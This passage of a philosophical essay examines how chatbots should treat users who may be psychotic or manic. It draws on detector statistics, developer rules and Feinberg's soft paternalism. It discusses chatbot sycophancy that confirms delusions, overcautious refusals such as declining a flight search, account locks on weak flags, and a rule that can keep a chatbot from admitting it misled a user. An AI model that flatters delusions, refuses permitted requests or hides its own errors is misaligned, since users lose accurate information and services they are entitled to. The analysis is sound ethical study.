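| A false or very strange claim | Ignorance, if a choice depends on the claim | The claim is true, or belongs to a religion or a novel |
| Every objection becomes part of the story | Impairment, because the belief looks fixed | Stubbornness, or weak objections |
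| Disorganised writing | Impairment at the time of writing | Voice dictation, a second language, a poem |
| Several nights without sleep | Impairment that may pass soon | A new baby, night shifts |
| A disclosed diagnosis | A higher chance of impairment at some times | He is well, and may have been for years |
| A sudden change from earlier messages | The start of an illness, or the effect of a drug | Somebody else is using the account |

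False content is the easiest sign of impairment to recognise and the least informative. Most people with false beliefs aren't ill, and a conversation in which a chatbot has supported a belief for weeks will contain plenty of false content. Fixedness is better evidence, but only after the user has heard a decent objection. If the chatbot has agreed with him for three weeks, the conversation doesn't yet show whether his belief is fixed.

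People often give too much weight to a diagnosis. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), which tested chatbots' responses to delusional beliefs, reports that cases have occurred among people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, people who were isolated, sleeping badly or taking stimulants, and people with no psychiatric history. A chatbot that was cautious only with users who disclosed a diagnosis would miss that last group. It would also insult many people with a diagnosis who were thinking clearly, and discourage them from mentioning it.

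A sudden change can be strong evidence, because the user's earlier messages show what is normal for that user. Suppose someone has asked for recipes in tidy sentences for a year and then sends forty messages between two and five in the morning about a code in the supermarket's prices. The change would be more worrying than any one of those messages. But to notice it, the company has to keep and compare a year of his conversations, and he may not want it to monitor his state of mind.

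A chatbot that sees only typed words lacks much of the evidence a psychiatrist would use. It can't hear how fast the man is speaking, smell alcohol on him, or see whether he looks frightened or amused. It doesn't know whether he has really been taking the tablets, and it can't be sure who is typing. It also can't compare his account with his sister's, and Wessely and colleagues' study suggests that the two might not match. Fluent prose doesn't show that he is thinking clearly, since he may have had another chatbot tidy it.

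Even perfect evidence of psychosis wouldn't show that the man's decision about his medicine depends on the delusion. The chatbot needs to know his reasons to judge that, so asking about the plan is more useful than asking more about the router.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties with a program that reads conversations and flags users who seem psychotic or manic. How useful the flags are depends heavily on how rare such users are.

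The best-known estimate is from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which reported possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania in around 0.07% of weekly users and about 0.01% of messages. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 people a week. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* cites Sharma and colleagues as finding comparable rates of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, though that is a different measure.

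If OpenAI's estimate is right, 700 of every million users show such signs. Assume a detector flags 90% of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 630 of the 700, but also 9,993 of the other 999,300. Only 630 of about 10,620 flags, or 6%, would be correct.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
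| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

Greater sensitivity would hardly help. If a detector caught all 700 but had a specificity of 99%, only 6.5% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

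Checking every message makes false alarms even more common. If a healthy user sends 100 messages a week and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is almost 10%.

Follow-up questions can improve these odds by serving as a second test. Suppose the chatbot asks every flagged user what would change his mind. If 80% of those who are really showing signs of an emergency give an answer that makes their belief look fixed, and 5% of the others do, then about 504 correct flags and 500 false ones remain. The share of correct flags rises from 6% to 50%, though the two tests together miss 196 of the original 700. The gain depends on the second test failing for different reasons from the first. A novelist who stays in character may fail both, since his narrator would say that nothing could change his mind.

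The 6% also applies only to a detector that screens everybody. If a man writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through his router, the chance that he is psychotic is surely far higher than seven in 10,000. Nobody knows the figure, but it might be one in three or one in ten. So the calculation is a strong argument against acting on a detector's flags alone, but a much weaker one against taking a particular message seriously.

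OpenAI's estimate itself depends on detection. The company calls it an initial analysis, says such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and warns that the figures may change significantly as its methods improve. If OpenAI counted the users its system flagged, the system's specificity would have to be at least about 99.93%, because there can't be more false alarms than flags. Even then, every flag could be wrong, or the system could be missing most of the people who are ill. OpenAI gives no sensitivity or specificity alongside the estimate.

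The percentages it does give concern the quality of replies. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's behaviour as compliant, against 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged whether individual replies were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* also reports on replies: Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% and 78% of test scenarios about suicide and self-harm. A chatbot can do well on such tests and still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. The closest thing to a detection result comes from Moore and colleagues, whose automated labels agreed only moderately with human readers.

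The 0.07% figure also doesn't measure non-voluntariness. It leaves out people like the man in variant B, who is misinformed but not ill, and it includes people whose illness has no bearing on what they are about to do. In Wessely and colleagues' hospital sample, 8% of patients said that their main delusion had stopped them from taking medication in the past month. If the same were true of the 630 correctly flagged users, about 50 of them, or roughly one flag in every 200, would be making the kind of choice that worries us in the router case. People in hospital aren't typical, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows that a sign of psychosis falls far short of establishing that a particular choice is non-voluntary.

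### The cost of each mistake

How much these errors matter depends on what the developer does with the flag. Let p be the chance that the user is making a dangerous choice that isn't voluntary enough. Acting has a benefit if he is and a cost if he isn't. On balance it is worth acting when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost,

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than cost ÷ (benefit + cost).

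**Withholding assent.** If the chatbot wrongly declines to agree with someone who is thinking clearly, he loses a "yes" that the chatbot had no grounds for. The novelist loses more, because he wanted a scene, but he can explain that in one sentence. The woman whose former husband really is tracking her phone loses little if the chatbot also tells her how to check. Agreeing with someone whose choice isn't voluntary may strengthen a delusion just as he is giving up his treatment. If we score the harm of wrongly declining at 1 and the harm avoided by rightly declining at 50, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

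Even that small threshold applies only if protection is the reason for declining. Honesty supports the same reply without any evidence about the user. It also applies to every user, whereas a detector with 90% sensitivity would miss 70 of the 700 users, and the chatbot would still agree with them.

**Locking an account.** Wrongly locking an account harms the user much more than wrongly withholding a "yes". A justified lock may also do less good than it seems, because it doesn't stop the man from throwing away his tablets and it ends a conversation that might have persuaded him to ring his doctor. Suppose the harm of a wrongful lock is 40 and the benefit of a justified one is 20. The threshold is then 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Neither the 6% after a flag nor the 50% after a follow-up question would reach it.

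These scores are invented, and someone who thinks locks save lives will choose others. If a justified lock did ten times as much good as a wrongful one did harm, the threshold would fall to 9%. The 6% flag would still fall short. A detector with 99.9% specificity would pass easily if its flags identified dangerous, non-voluntary choices, but they don't. A company that wants to lock accounts for users' own good therefore needs evidence both that the particular user's choice isn't voluntary and that locks prevent the harm.

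Feinberg would dislike this method because he doesn't think a voluntary choice may be overruled whenever the expected benefits to other users are large enough. At 99% specificity, a company that locked every flagged account would wrongly lock out about sixteen people for each person it rightly locked out. We could represent his view by giving extremely high weight to the harm of wrongly overruling someone. The threshold for locking an account would then be close to certainty. The threshold for withholding assent wouldn't change, because a chatbot doesn't overrule anyone by declining to agree. So the two responses need very different amounts of evidence whether we reason as Feinberg does or simply add up harms and benefits.

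A company could make a lock less burdensome by keeping it short and having a person review it, which would be closer to Feinberg's tribunal. But with 800 million weekly users, a detector with 99% specificity would produce about 8.5 million flags a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who weren't ill. At 99.9% specificity, it would take about 2,700. A large company could afford that, but five minutes is very little time to decide whether a stranger's choice is voluntary.

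Milder measures need less evidence. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes automatically routing the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to a model better suited to them. A user redirected by mistake gets a slightly different reply, so a fairly weak signal is enough. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active when they ask, though it would be more open to tell them without being asked.

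### What developers tell their chatbots to do

Some of the developers' written rules apply to everyone, and others depend on signs of illness. A chatbot needs evidence about the user's state of mind only to apply the second kind.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the chatbot should by default not mislead anyone, even with a white lie, and shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. It would have to decline to confirm the router story whether the user was a telephone engineer or a man in a psychotic episode. Fiction is an exception because someone who asks for made-up facts doesn't expect the truth, so the chatbot can write the novelist's scene.

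The Model Spec also has a rule, "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", which in part bars the chatbot from affirming "any ungrounded belief that might lead to mental or emotional distress". This part depends on the belief and its likely effects, not on whether the user is ignorant or impaired. It therefore covers a lucid amateur physicist whose theory will probably end in disappointment, but it may not cover a widow who takes comfort in feeling her husband's presence.

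OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. Users can set aside the rules on lying and flattery by explicit instruction, but not the rule on delusions, because OpenAI places it at the "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override. While the honesty rules apply, they are enough to keep the chatbot from confirming the router story. The rule on delusions makes the most difference once a user has waived honesty, when it overrides his explicit choice for the sake of his own welfare.

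Under the same rule, the chatbot should look for potential signs of delusion or mania and respond safely. Here OpenAI does rely on evidence about the user. One of its examples goes well beyond withholding agreement. A user says he feels incredible after two nights without sleep and is getting closer to universal truths. He asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the chatbot suggests that he rest and talk to a professional or someone he trusts, and it doesn't provide any flights.

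Searching for flights is an ordinary service, so refusing it for his own good is mildly paternalistic. The evidence of non-voluntariness is better than usual, because he has volunteered the lost sleep, the elation and the sudden plan. But the harm is modest, since most people can recover from buying an unwise ticket to Iceland, and he can find one elsewhere in a minute. On Feinberg's scale, this looks more like the icy pond than the deep stream, which calls for warning him without holding him back. A soft paternalist could accept the refusal as a short delay if the chatbot agreed to search once he had slept and still wanted to go. Alternatively, the chatbot could express the same concern and show him only refundable fares.

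OpenAI is more cautious about stronger measures. In conversations about mental health, the chatbot shouldn't offer diagnoses or recommend particular medicines, and should "never change or quit the conversation". That rules out the chatbot itself locking the man out, which fits the high threshold for locks. The chatbot can still urge him to talk to whoever prescribed the antipsychotic before he stops taking it. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, and according to the release notes, the new version clarifies how the chatbot should handle false or unsupported premises.

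Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chatbot, Claude, which are the standing instructions it places before each conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to assume that the user is a capable adult unless Claude suspects the user is a minor. This applies Feinberg's presumption to everyone. Anthropic also describes Claude as honest by default and willing to push back, which also requires no evidence about the user.

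Under a separate instruction, if Claude notices signs that someone is "unknowingly experiencing" symptoms such as mania or psychosis, it should avoid reinforcing the relevant beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest a professional or a trusted person. The word "unknowingly" makes this closer to a test of voluntariness than anything in OpenAI's rule. A woman who writes that she has schizophrenia, hears her neighbours through the wall and knows it is probably her illness doesn't need Claude to tell her that.

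To avoid treating disagreement as a symptom, Anthropic adds that Claude shouldn't count a reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality or name a diagnosis that the user hasn't mentioned. It urges caution partly because Claude can't verify what users tell it. In ambiguous cases, though, it tells Claude to try to ensure that the person is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way", which is a standard of welfare rather than voluntariness. A soft paternalist would leave alone a smoker who understands the risks, even though he isn't approaching things in a healthy way.

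Another instruction works badly for the man in variant B. When Claude is concerned about someone's mental health, it should raise its concerns gently and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior." This may be sensible with a frightened man in a psychotic episode, who could work a long review of the conversation into his delusion. But the man in variant B most needs Claude to admit that it told him there was a pattern and had no good grounds for saying so. Anthropic also tells Claude in the same prompt to own its mistakes, which conflicts with this instruction. A developer who expects every such user to be impaired can end up withholding the information that would make an ignorant user's choice voluntary.

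The software developer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic leaves crucial portions of Claude's system prompt unpublished. He quotes an exchange in which Claude said that one of these portions contains the rules for ending a conversation. A chatbot's account of its own instructions isn't entirely reliable, but if this one is right, users can't see how much evidence Anthropic requires before Claude may end a conversation.

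OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its products don't yet fully follow it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well they do. To test the rules that depend on signs of illness, a developer would need conversations with people who are ill and with healthy people who sound ill, such as novelists, devout believers, exhausted parents and women whose former husbands really are tracking their phones. The share of the healthy group whom the chatbot didn't treat as psychotic would give an estimate of its specificity for the people it is most likely to misjudge.

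## Users who knowingly ask for agreement

A chatbot's best reason for not confirming the router story is honesty, but a "yes" doesn't deceive a user who asks for it knowing that he would get one whatever the facts. The company still has no duty to offer insincere agreement. But if it offers role-play to everyone else and refuses him because it thinks role-play is bad for him, it is acting paternalistically. Soft paternalism allows that refusal only if his request isn't voluntary enough, given what he stands to lose.

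Requests that users make in advance are harder to judge. A user may not have foreseen what has happened since, and it isn't obvious that a choice he made in January should still apply in June.

### Fiction and comfort

The novelist in variant C is the easy case because he knows what he is asking for and risks very little. A soft paternalist has no reason to make the chatbot interrupt the scene, however disturbing the narrator becomes.

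But the novelist has asked for agreement only inside the story. If he stops and asks whether a router could really carry such messages, he is asking as himself, and a "yes" would mislead him. People can go from asking within a story to asking as themselves without noticing, as one of Moore and colleagues' participants did. So if the narrator moves into the novelist's own street, or starts taking a drug that the novelist once mentioned taking himself, the chatbot can step outside the story and ask about it. Answering takes a real novelist a few seconds. His request for agreement doesn't bind him either, since he can end the scene whenever he likes.

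(A man who really believed in the messages could claim to be writing a novel in order to get his "yes", and the chatbot might not notice. But he would know that he had got it by asking for a story, which ought to make it worth less to him as evidence.)

Suppose a woman lives alone and believes that her neighbours send her friendly greetings through her router. Her brother and doctor have told her that this isn't true. She can correctly repeat a technician's explanation of the router's lights but doesn't accept it. In the evenings she wants a chatbot to agree with her because the flat then feels less empty, not because she is checking whether her belief is true. She says she knows the chatbot would agree with anyone who asked.

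The user's belief may well be a delusion, but in asking for agreement she isn't mistaken about what the chatbot's agreement is worth. She risks little as long as she only talks, so her choice is voluntary enough that a soft paternalist has to respect it, even if he finds the arrangement sad.

Nightly agreement may strengthen her belief even though she knows it is insincere. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a user who knew that the chatbot might flatter them learned to discount constant flattery, but occasional flattery could still mislead them. So a chatbot that always agrees, and says that it does, may be safer for this woman than one that agrees now and then. However, the simulated user reasoned perfectly, and kind words can sway a lonely person even when she has good reason to discount them.

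She has asked the chatbot only for company. If she begins quoting it to her brother as proof, or asks it whether she should sell the flat because a greeting told her to, she has started treating its agreement as evidence.

### Turning disagreement off and then falling ill

A man grows tired of a chatbot correcting his poems and political views, so he sets it never to disagree with him. Five months later, he has his first psychotic episode, comes to believe that his neighbours are signalling to him, and asks the chatbot to confirm it.

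He chose voluntarily in January. As Arneson explains, Feinberg's idea of sovereignty lets people take on commitments and give up rights over their own distant future, so a past voluntary choice can rightfully limit a present one. People need some power of this kind to take out a mortgage, for example.

But the man's choice in January covered only the risks he was considering then. He accepted the risk of writing bad poems but didn't consider the risk of missing a warning that he might be ill. Similarly, a woman who tells her bank to stop calling about unusual payments while she is abroad hasn't agreed to silence when a thief empties her account six months later. Graver harms also call for more voluntary choices. A setting the man changed in a moment of irritation is enough reason to go along with him about his poems, but not nearly enough when he may be psychotic. The chatbot can therefore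 disagree with him in June without overruling anything he decided.

Suppose instead that the company had asked him whether the chatbot should go on agreeing if he seemed seriously ill, and he had said yes. If he had never been ill, he would hardly have known what he was accepting, like Feinberg's heroin user, who has the facts but no feeling for them. Someone who has been through three episodes would understand the choice better. He may prefer a chatbot that humours him to one that argues with him, because the arguments frightened him last time. A soft paternalist can't dismiss that preference just because most people would choose differently. But it covers only how the chatbot should talk to him. If he decides in June to stop his medicine, his January instruction doesn't make that new choice voluntary.

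### Asking in advance to be contradicted

A woman with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and usually depression, gives the opposite instruction. While she is well, she writes, "If I'm up at four in the morning with a business that can't fail, tell me it looks like last spring, and don't help me order stock." In April, up at four in the morning, she tells the chatbot to forget the instruction because she has never felt better.

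Psychiatric patients already make arrangements like this. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well sets out how others should treat them in a later crisis. In a self-binding directive, the patient also consents beforehand to involuntary admission or treatment and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances it covers, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study. A patient can write an ordinary directive alone, but a member of the treatment team has to sign a self-binding one with her. Self-binding directives, which ethicists also call Ulysses contracts, can specify ways of calming a crisis as well as drugs. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023).

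Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of binding themselves in advance. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported the diagnosis. About 77% thought it was a good idea for people to state that their advance care plan should hold even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, while 13% were unsure and 10% disagreed. Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote: "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Many supporters had experienced compulsion, with 36% reporting at least one involuntary detention, against 25% of opponents. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% regarded their thinking when unwell as valid, and people with that view might tell a chatbot to leave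 them alone.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only 5.6% of the charity's mailing list completed it, including carers, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. It also measured attitudes, not outcomes. When Gergel and colleagues searched the literature in 2020, they found only three very small interview studies of self-binding directives in psychiatry, along with ethical and legal arguments. So there is reasonable evidence that some patients want to bind themselves, but very little on whether those who do fare better.

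The woman's instruction is at least well informed, and she wrote it for this situation. Whether it binds her depends partly on how ill she is. If mania has already left her unable to weigh risks, her attempt to cancel is non-voluntary, and a soft paternalist can hold her to the instruction. But people write these directives so that help will come early, while they can still reason. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that the contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. If the woman can still reason, her instruction and her attempt to cancel it are both voluntary choices, and they conflict.

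Feinberg's view can let the earlier decision override the later one, which many people would find hard to accept. If a patient tells her dentist in the waiting room to keep drilling whatever she says, and then tells him to stop, he should stop. *Binding the Self* (2023) defends a narrower rule, on which the earlier decision has authority only if it expresses the person's current values better than her present decision does. The bipolar woman's instruction meets this condition if in April she still cares about her savings but no longer sees the danger to them, and not if she has thought it over and would now rather take risks. The legal scholar Witmer-Rich finds that criminal law recognises irrevocable advance consent only in limited circumstances and would have to change to reflect Feinberg's view.

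A chatbot can avoid much of this difficulty. Telling her that tonight looks like last spring doesn't interfere with her, so it can do that whether or not the instruction binds her. It needs the authority she gave it earlier only to refuse the stock order or ring her husband. For those steps, she could agree at the outset that the instruction ends only if she still wants to cancel it forty-eight hours after first asking. If she has really changed her mind, she waits two days, which is close to the brief delay that Feinberg allows.

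### Gratitude that comes later

The chatbot is permitted to refuse to give in to the bipolar woman because of what she asked for beforehand. A developer might argue more simply that users will be glad afterwards that the chatbot stood up to them. She probably will be, but her thanks in May add nothing to that permission.

Arneson's point about young smokers applies here too. If a choice is voluntary enough now, expecting the person to endorse the interference later doesn't make the interference soft paternalism. People take on debts that their older selves will think unwise, and the debts are still valid. Pope gives a starker example in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*. A poor family forces its daughter to marry a rich prince, and she comes to agree that she is better off. He thinks the family was still wrong to force her.

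Later gratitude may also be unreliable, because people looking back tend to play down what they went through. Chwang, who defends consent after the event, replies that the same distortions affect consent beforehand, since people agree to future treatment without picturing the unpleasant parts. He concludes that the distortions discredit uninformed consent, whether it comes before or after the event, but not later consent as such. This is a fair answer to the worry about reliability, but Arneson's point is about who had the right to decide at the time. Criminal law supports Arneson on that question, since, according to Witmer-Rich, it rejects retrospective consent completely.

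Gratitude can still be useful evidence that a user acted from ignorance. For example, the man in variant B might say afterwards that he is grateful and would have kept taking his medicine if anyone had told him how the chatbot picked its facts. But we can't learn anything about the original choice of the woman with the friendly neighbours from her gratitude if she feels it only after years of contradiction have worn her down.

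### Refusing the lucid woman

Hard paternalism might justify refusing her even though soft paternalism can't. In *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope argues that a hard paternalist may restrict someone's liberty if and only if seven conditions hold.

| Pope's condition | The woman who wants company |
| --- | --- |
| There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold | Not met, because the studies mostly concern people who trusted what a chatbot told them |
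| The aim is to protect her from significant harm | Not met while she only talks |
| She has a weak interest in acting as she likes here, or a strong but irrational one | Open to dispute |
| No morally preferable, less restrictive alternative is available | Not met, because the chatbot could warn or remind her |
| The restriction is very likely to work | Doubtful, because she can go to another chatbot |
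| It prevents more harm than it causes | Unknown, because it may leave her lonelier |
| It restricts her no more than necessary | Met only if the chatbot declines this subject and goes on talking to her |

Pope wants strong evidence partly because people have often used protection as a pretext. In an 1872 case, for instance, American judges cited women's natural "timidity and delicacy" to keep them out of the legal profession. A company worried about lawsuits also has a motive to describe its caution as concern for users. Pope thinks that in doubtful cases the person should be left free to choose.

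He also allows hard paternalism only to prevent harm. Nobody may force adults to do press-ups or look at great art, however much good it would do them. So a company can't refuse the woman's request on the grounds that true beliefs would enrich her life.

The third condition is the most troubling for anyone with a delusion. Drivers who don't wear seat belts seldom care much about it, so a seat belt law intrudes very little on them. A BASE jumper, who parachutes from buildings, cares a great deal, and outsiders can see what he gets out of it despite the danger. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood has long-established religious grounds. Pope contrasts them with a man described by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who has plucked out an eye and cut off a hand because he thinks his religion requires it. Beauchamp and Childress stipulate that he isn't insane. The man asks his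 psychiatrist a question whose true answer would lead him to injure himself again. Pope thinks the psychiatrist is permitted to lie, because the man's belief has no rational basis.

If this condition depends only on whether the belief is rational, it gives deluded people almost no protection and favours beliefs with a long tradition over beliefs that somebody holds alone. Pope limits these problems by requiring others to defer unless the irrationality is beyond reasonable dispute, much as a judge may set aside a verdict only if no rational jury could have reached it. The woman easily passes that test, because even a person who thinks the greetings are absurd can understand why she wants comfort.

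Pope's conditions come closer to justifying a refusal if she says that she will stop her insulin because she takes the greetings to mean she is cured. The harm is then grave, and the chatbot deprives her of little by refusing to agree. But she is wrong about a fact on which her life depends, so a soft paternalist can refuse as well. Only a hard paternalist would refuse if she knew she would die without insulin, had reasons of her own good enough to meet Feinberg's high standard, and wanted encouragement, but such users must be very rare.

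The antipaternalist would object even there. Feinberg wrote that self-rule requires "a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly, to take big risks". In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists, it doesn't help her to argue that he would agree with her under better conditions, because the decision is his and he has made it. Enoch calls this concern sovereignty. He distinguishes it from a concern that people should live by commitments they identify with, where what someone would have agreed to can sometimes matter. A patient who refuses a transfusion from fear of needles may wish he didn't have the fear, while a Christian Scientist endorses her refusal. If the woman wishes she didn't need to hear "yes" every evening, a refusal may conflict less with who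 she is, but she still hasn't consented to it.

Hard paternalists needn't pretend that she has. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, urges them to drop arguments from consent and say openly that the benefit outweighs the loss of liberty. Feinberg himself moved some way towards weighing in the last of his four volumes where, as Pope reports, he conceded that paternalist reasons always have some weight, though rarely enough to prevail. An antipaternalist who accepts this has to look at each case, but the woman's case should give him little trouble because it involves so little harm.

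### A setting that turns disagreement off

Under OpenAI's rules, users can waive honesty but not the ban on encouraging delusions, so the woman may not get her "yes". The company could defend the ban without appealing to hard paternalism. Like the red-clothing law, the ban might be a soft paternalist measure if most people who would waive it were ill or misinformed and the company could not easily tell them from the others. A company could begin to test whether that is true by offering the setting with a plain explanation and seeing who chose it and what they did next.

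If a company lets adults switch off disagreement, a soft paternalist must allow them to use the setting for fiction, for rehearsing an argument, or for comfort. They shouldn't have to prove they are competent or give a reason that others find good. When they turn the setting on, the company can tell them that the chatbot will now agree regardless of the facts. It can also ask what they would like the chatbot to do if they seem unwell.

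The waiver lapses when a user starts to rely on the chatbot's agreement to make a dangerous choice, because he is then treating that agreement as evidence, which he had agreed not to do. It also lapses when he seems too ill to judge the danger and made no provision for this while he was well. On any view, it lapses when other people are at risk, since he can waive only his own protection. In each case, it need lapse only for the subject in question. The woman who asks about her insulin should get a straight answer about it, and the chatbot can then return to its usual conversation with her.

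The chatbot needs somewhat more evidence to disagree with these users than with others, because they lose something they expressly asked for. If we raise our made-up figure for the harm of wrongly declining from 1 to 5 and keep the benefit at 50, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 9%. A flag from a detector that is right 6% of the time would then not be enough to suspend a user's instruction to agree. A message from a man who says he is about to stop his antipsychotic might be. The chatbot should tell him that it is setting his instruction aside, and why. If he replies that his psychiatrist is tapering the drug, it can follow his instruction again and praise his poems.
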